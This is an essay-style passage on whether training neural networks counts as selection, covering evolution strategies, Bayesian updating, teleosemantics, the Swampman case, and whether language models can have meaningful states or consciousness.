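AI systems have begun to build on one another's results, and developers copy the models that do well and abandon the rest, so selection already plays some part in machine intelligence. Some researchers also describe the training of a single network as a kind of selection. If they are right, the necessity of method (the claim that only variation and selection can build intelligence) is nearly trivial, because every trained network would count as a product of selection. Whether training counts as selection may also matter for the constitutive claim. If thoughts mean something only because selection gave them a function, training might give a machine the history it needs.

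### The same equation for beetles and beliefs

A standard equation for natural selection has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs when new evidence comes in. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, sets them side by side. In words, they are:

new share of a type = old share × its fitness / average fitness

new probability of a hypothesis = old probability × its likelihood / overall probability of the evidence

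A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a population contains three types of beetle that differ only in how many survive the winter. Suppose also that someone draws a red marble from one of three bags without knowing which one, and that the bags contain 20%, 40% and 90% red marbles. The same table describes both cases.

| Beetle type or bag | Share or probability before | Survival rate or chance of red | Product | Share or probability after |
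|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 12% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 90% | 18% | 45% |

The products add up to 40%, and dividing each by this total gives the last column.

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed the match between Bayesian updating and the selection equation. Both treat Bayesian updating as a special case of the selection equation, which also covers situations that Bayes' theorem doesn't, such as those where a type's success depends on how common it is. For example, a harmless fly that looks like a wasp does best when such flies are rare, because birds then have little chance to learn that they are harmless, whereas the chance of drawing a red marble doesn't depend on how many people believe in bag C.

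In *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016), John Campbell draws the stronger conclusion that natural selection is Bayesian inference, and he extends this to culture and science. But the match holds only while no new types appear. In the table, selection raises the average survival rate from 40% to 57.5% in one winter. However many winters follow, the average can't exceed 90%, the rate for the best type already present. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, just as a hypothesis given a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

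Mutation removes this ceiling, but it has no counterpart in Bayes' theorem. Akyıldız showed in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) that it corresponds to a forecaster allowing for the hidden facts to have changed since the last observation, as if someone might have swapped the bags. Iacovacci instead compares each mutation to an experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated patient. This comparison accounts for mutation, though so far only in asexual organisms in an unchanging environment.

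### Finding a slope with random mutants

A closer link between evolution and neural networks comes from evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms that engineers use to train networks. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans et al., 2017) describes a two-step loop. The program makes many copies of a network, each with small random changes, and scores them. It then combines all the scores to estimate which direction of change would improve the original network, and adjusts the network in that direction.

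For a network with a single weight *w*, the estimated slope of the score *F* is the average of

*ε* × *F*(*w* + *σε*) / *σ*,

where *σ* is the size of the changes and *ε* is a random number. Suppose *w* is 1, the score is −(*w* − 3)<sup>2</sup>, and the program tries one mutant at 1.1 and one at 0.9, so that *σ* is 0.1 and *ε* is 1 and then −1. The mutants score −3.61 and −4.41. The average is (−36.1 + 44.1) / 2 = 4, which is exactly the slope that calculus gives. The program has found a gradient without doing any calculus on the network. As *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out, this works even when the score changes in sudden jumps and has no ordinary slope to calculate.

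A population isn't necessary. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied networks trained by random mutation, in which mutations were kept or rejected according to their effect on the error. They proved that if the mutations are very small, this process is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise, and that the noise cancels out when averaged over many runs. In simulations, the match also held for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

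This is essentially the method that Hinton describes as hopelessly slow. Both he and Whitelam and colleagues can be right, because two methods can follow the same path but need very different amounts of computation. In a network with a billion weights, only about one part in 30,000 of a typical random mutation points in the best direction. Measuring the effect of each weight separately would take a billion runs of the network. Backpropagation calculates all billion effects with about as much computation as three runs.

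The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has been on both sides of the argument about such likenesses. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V.*, dismissed the Bayesian analogy as "little more than a match of labels". More recently, Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, put natural selection, Bayesian updating and gradient descent into one formula:

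Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Here Δ*θ* is the change in a trait or weight, *f* is the slope of performance, *M* rescales the step, *b* covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and *ξ* is noise.

In natural selection, *M* measures how much the population varies. If leg length has a variance of 4 square centimetres, and each extra centimetre raises an animal's relative fitness by 5%, then selection lengthens the average leg by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 centimetres in a generation. If all the legs are the same length, selection doesn't change the average, however useful longer legs would be. Gradient descent, by contrast, can adjust a weight that has never varied.

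Frank presents the formula as a way of dividing up change, not as a discovery about how any particular process works. It is useful for comparing algorithms, but it can't show that they are all evolution, because different processes can share an equation, as a pendulum and some electrical circuits do.

### What gradient descent does without

| | Natural selection | Evolution strategies | Gradient descent |
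|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of types in a population | One set of weights | One set of weights |
| Where the direction comes from | Which variants leave more offspring | The scores of random variants | A calculation from the network's error |
| Role of copying | Passes improvements to the next generation | Makes temporary test versions | None |

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, still find a kind of selection in the last column. A large network starts with a huge number of random weight patterns, and training strengthens those that reduce the error and weakens the others. They add that this selection happens only once, because training can't produce new variation that builds on what the network has already learned. When the network learns a new task, the new gradient affects all its weights and tends to destroy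 its old skills, unless developers keep mixing in old examples. Evolution is usually better at preserving existing abilities, because it can often change one part of an organism without changing the rest.

Their description is partly right about the early stages of training, but it understates how much the weights change. A trained network's final weights were not already present in the initial random mixture to be selected by training.

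Following a calculated direction isn't always an advantage. Zare cites 2011 experiments in which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved simulated robots to get through mazes. Robots rewarded for ending up closer to the exit often got stuck in dead ends that led toward it, and rewarding new behavior regardless of the exit worked better. A gradient can mislead in the same way because it gives only the slope at the network's current position. Blind variation occasionally produces a change that looks worse but turns out to be useful, as happened in the evolution of EQU in Avida.

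Whether the claim that intelligence must be produced by selection holds therefore depends on how broadly one defines selection. If any process that strengthens what works is selection, gradient descent qualifies, but so does guessing which bag a marble came from, and the claim excludes almost nothing. If selection requires variants that copy themselves and pass on their differences, the claim is interesting but false, since gradient descent has produced systems that prove new theorems.

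### Blind variation as a theory of all knowledge

Defenders of a broader view would say that the search still happens but is hidden. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge comes from "blind variation and selective retention". By "blind" he meant that nothing about a variation guarantees in advance that it will succeed. The philosopher Karl Popper similarly described science as bold guesses followed by attempts to refute them. Daniel Dennett added that some animals can test actions in their heads, so they can reject a bad idea instead of dying from it. AlphaZero's search does something similar with chess moves.

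The biologist Gerald Edelman, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies, argued in the 1970s and 1980s that experience selects among groups of neurons much as the immune system selects among cells. The immune system improves its antibodies by making a huge variety of cells and multiplying those that recognise an invader. Young brains do grow far more synapses than they keep, and they prune the weaker ones. But Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, objected that groups of neurons don't copy themselves. Without copying, a brain can select among its existing connections, but it can't accumulate improvements over generations as genes do.

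Other critics point out that scientists rarely guess at random. A chemist looking for a new drug starts with molecules similar to ones that work. Campbell answered that the shortcuts that let people avoid blind search are knowledge that earlier blind search must have produced. On this view, backpropagation is a shortcut that evolved brains happened to find after many failed ideas.

This answer defends the theory by weakening it. Variation and selection no longer have to occur in the making of a particular intelligence, only somewhere in the past of whatever made it. This is very close to the historical necessity that Hinton defends. It also gives engineers no reason to prefer evolutionary algorithms, because they can use a shortcut equally well without having to discover it.

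### How selection could give a state its meaning

Philosophers who hold the constitutive claim care about selection for a different reason. They want to explain how a physical state, such as a burst of activity in some cells, can be about something else.

Certain cells in a frog's eye fire when a fly passes, and the frog's tongue shoots out. Being caused by flies is not enough to make the firing mean "fly". Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nobody thinks that the tree has thoughts about its age. The frog's cells also fire at a passing pellet. If firing meant whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog could never be mistaken.

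Ruth Millikan's solution, now known as teleosemantics, is that the cells have a function, just as a heart does. The frog has them because they helped its ancestors catch food. When they fire at a pellet, they fail to perform this function, so the frog has made a mistake. The theory explains error without assuming that anyone interprets the cells.

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, thought that only a certain kind of learning could produce real beliefs. Suppose a rat hears a tone whenever pressing a lever will bring food. Some state in its brain already responds to the tone, and training connects that state to the lever-pressing movement because of what it indicates. The state has then acquired the job of indicating the tone within the rat's own life. Inherited reflexes don't produce beliefs, in his view, because they work the same way whatever the individual animal has experienced.

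Selection doesn't always settle what a state means. In a frog's pond, nearly every small dark moving thing was an insect, so selection for catching insects was also selection for catching small dark moving things. Jerry Fodor thought this refuted the theory that selection determines meaning. Millikan answers that the frog's state means something like "food", because only food benefited the frog's ancestors. Karen Neander prefers "small, dark and moving", because the frog's cells respond to those features.

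*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Selection can favour a state for guiding behaviour only if another part of the organism already uses it that way. The theory may explain what such a state means, but not how organisms began using such states.

### Swampman

The accidental double, which has no beliefs on Millikan's account, comes from a 1986 lecture by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. He imagined lightning striking a dead tree near him in a swamp, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, goes to his house and appears to write philosophy. Davidson said that this "Swampman" couldn't recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and couldn't mean what he meant by "house", because it had never learned the word. His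 reasons concerned how people learn words, not natural selection, but the case became the standard counterexample to teleosemantics.

It is a powerful one because Swampman seems to have everything that matters. If someone asks it where the nearest exit is, it will answer correctly, for the same physical reasons Davidson would have. Its lack of a past can't change what its neurons do next. So if beliefs explain behaviour, and Swampman behaves just as Davidson would, it seems arbitrary to say that only Davidson has beliefs.

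Among the theory's defenders, Millikan accepts that Swampman doesn't think. On this view, Swampman's states are like a perfect forgery of a banknote, which isn't money because it didn't come from the mint. David Papineau argues that the theory is about what beliefs are in the actual world, as chemistry is about what water is, so intuitions about an imaginary case can't refute it. Others drop the appeal to history and define a state's function by what it does now or by how it would help in the future. On these definitions, Swampman can think, but it is harder to distinguish a state's function from its side effects.

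Nicholas Shea, a philosopher who works on representation in the brain, softens the Swampman problem by giving weight to learning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that, on this view, Swampman's states would have no content when the lightning struck, but would start to acquire it once it acted, got feedback and settled into ways of behaving that worked. The paper also points out that a theory based on evolutionary history alone will struggle with artificial systems. Including learning helps with both problems, and most defenders of historical theories have a reason to include it anyway. Nobody inherits a concept of uranium or democracy, so a theory that recognised only natural selection would have trouble with most of what people think about.

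### Whether training supplies the history

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training can give a language model's internal states the kind of history they need to be about things in the world. On their account, a state is about something only if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection or learning has kept it because it carries that information.

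Carrying information is the easier condition to meet. A language model has had no direct contact with uranium, but neither have most people, who learned about it from others. The text used to train a model comes from people who had contact with the world, or with others who did, so it contains information about the world.

Selection is harder to establish, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later fine-tuning. People rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, a second network learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to score well. An answer's truth depends on the world, so the internal states that survive this process do so partly because they track the world. When the model then states a falsehood, it fails at a function it acquired in training, much like the frog that snaps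 at a pellet.

They make a weaker claim about pretraining alone. Pretraining favours compact rules over memorised text, which is apparently why the model trained on Othello moves kept track of the board. But ordinary conversation lacks Othello's strict rules, so they expect pretraining to supply the right history only in limited areas.

Their theory has an odd consequence, which they accept. A new network's random starting weights could happen to match those of a fully trained model, though for a trillion 16-bit weights the odds against this are about 1 followed by 4.8 trillion zeros to one. According to their theory, this "Swamp LLM" would give the same answers as the trained model, but none of its states would be about anything. Even brief further training would begin to change that. An ordinary copy is different because its weights come from the trained model and so share its history.

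A robot body makes no difference by itself, either. In Google's SayCan system, a language model broke instructions into steps and separate software moved the robot, but the model learned nothing from whether the steps worked. For a later system, RT-2, engineers trained the network itself to turn images and instructions into actions that achieve particular goals, which plausibly gave its internal states a new function.

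Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training is a form of selection, but argues that it selects for states that produce text people like. A frog goes hungry if its detectors fail, whereas a language model's states depend on people's approval, so any connection to the world belongs to the people judging the text. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model to Mars. They soon use words such as "outside" differently, because going outside can kill them, but the model keeps suggesting a walk in the fresh air until somebody trains it on new text.

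A model with the information that it is on Mars would probably not make that mistake, since people have written about the Martian atmosphere. Cojocariu's point holds for things nobody has written down, and it resembles Sutton's complaint that a model's weights stop changing once people start using it. But Cojocariu's point applies less to newer training methods. When a model learns by writing programs that either run or crash, its success doesn't depend on whether a reader likes the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about robots in a Brains Blog post, and they also suggest that what such systems represent may not match human concepts at all.

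Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a middle position. On this view, referring to something is more like using a set of abilities than attaching a label. These abilities include telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepting corrections and keeping to the topic. A language model can have a version of them because human practice has left patterns in language, and training turns those patterns into stable numerical relationships. Rhee calls the result derivative reference because it depends on the people whose practice left the patterns.

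Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly do not claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what their conclusion is worth, then, since models might be just as successful without it. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on their blog post, worries that the standard is too low. Engineers also tune a heating system's controller until its internal states guide successful behaviour, but few people would say that it has thoughts. One could reply that the controller has a tiny amount of content, as single cells in the visual system do, and that thinking requires much more. But then selective history does little to explain why a person has a mind and a heating system doesn't.

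The comparison between selection and gradient descent also raises a technical doubt. In the philosopher Justin Garson's version of the theory, a trait gets a function only if it did better than rivals in some population. Synapses that compete in a growing brain meet this condition. A single network whose weights gradually shift may not, unless one follows Erden and Faltings and treats its initial patterns as the rivals. But it would be strange if a model trained by evolution strategies could have meaningful states and a nearly identical one trained by backpropagation couldn't. The theory seems to require that a state exist because of what it does, and both methods meet that requirement. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly allows either evolution or training to supply the conditions in which a state carries information.

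If training does count, the constitutive claim doesn't rule out digital minds. The models that people build could have meaning under that claim, even though the Swamp LLM, which will never exist, could not.

### Whether a mind has to be alive

Another tradition holds that life itself, not selection, separates minds from machines. In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson starts with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. A cell constantly rebuilds the membrane and molecules that keep it alive, and it falls apart if this rebuilding stops. Sugar is food for the bacterium only because the bacterium needs it to survive. Thompson thinks mind begins with a body whose survival is at stake. A language model has no such needs, and its weights can stay unchanged on a disk for years.

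Functionalists reply that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, such as storing a fact and using it to guide action, regardless of what it is made of. The theories imply different conclusions about the same cases.

| | Has the right history | Maintains itself as a living body | Does the right job now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swampman | Not until it learns something | Yes | Yes |
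| A trained language model | Yes, if training counts | No | For many tasks |
| The Swamp LLM | Not until further training | No | For the same tasks |

Swampman would pass Thompson's test because it breathes and digests, and so would a cell that chemists assembled from scratch. Thompson's view therefore doesn't imply that a mind needs an evolutionary past, though every living thing so far has had one.

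A functionalist can also ask what self-maintenance contributes to thinking. A patient in intensive care may still be able to do mental arithmetic while machines take over breathing and feeding. A defender of Thompson's view would answer that the patient's cells are still keeping themselves alive, which is true but doesn't explain why arithmetic should depend on it. If what matters is a certain kind of organisation, engineers could try to build it, perhaps in a robot that has to find energy and repair itself. Thompson would say that a robot made of finished parts is still very different from a cell that makes its own parts. That is a fair point about construction, but it leaves open whether the robot would be any worse at solving problems.

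In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman do try to show that it would be worse. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities that things offer to someone with a goal. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or hold a door shut, and nobody can list all its possible uses in advance. They argue that an algorithm can work only with possibilities its program already defines. Organisms can find new ones because they have their own goals, which come from having to stay alive. They conclude that AI in its current algorithmic form can't achieve general intelligence.

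No one can list every use of a screwdriver, but a learning system can find new ones if it can work out what a long, thin piece of metal will do. Similarly, a finite program can produce and interpret English sentences that no one has written before, without a list of every possible sentence. Gopnik's experiment with the teapot suggested that language models in 2023 were worse than children at finding new uses for objects. Since then, AI has applied existing mathematics in ways that its inventors never considered, which looks very much like finding a new affordance, at least among ideas. The argument is stronger about goals, because people still choose most of the problems that these systems work on. However, a system that solves almost any problem someone gives it would be extremely intelligent by most standards, even if it never chose one for itself.

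### Anil Seth's case against conscious machines

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He doubts that computation alone is enough for experience, and suspects that a simulated brain wouldn't feel anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. A computer's program is separate from its hardware, but a brain's activity can't be cleanly separated from its physical material, because its cells are also keeping themselves alive. Seth thinks the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and that emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of this.

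The usual reply is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. The patient keeps behaving normally, so it is hard to see when the experience would disappear. Seth questions whether such parts are possible, because a neuron does much more than pass on signals, and a part that did everything a neuron does might have to be another living cell.

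Seth thinks this position deserves to be taken seriously but doesn't claim to have proved it, and he allows that machines could become conscious if they became more like living things. Even if he is right, his position implies little about intelligence, which he distinguishes from consciousness. He thinks people assume the two go together largely because they do in humans. Few people suspect that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has feelings, although it solved a problem that biologists had worked on for 50 years. A chatbot built from similar components seems more likely to be conscious mainly because it talks.

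Seth's view implies a limit on machine intelligence only if there are problems that a being without experiences can't solve. Judging how another person feels might be one, since people often seem to do it by imagining themselves in the same situation. But a system could also learn to make such judgements from the way people describe their feelings. Testing its accuracy would show how well it does this, but not whether it feels anything.
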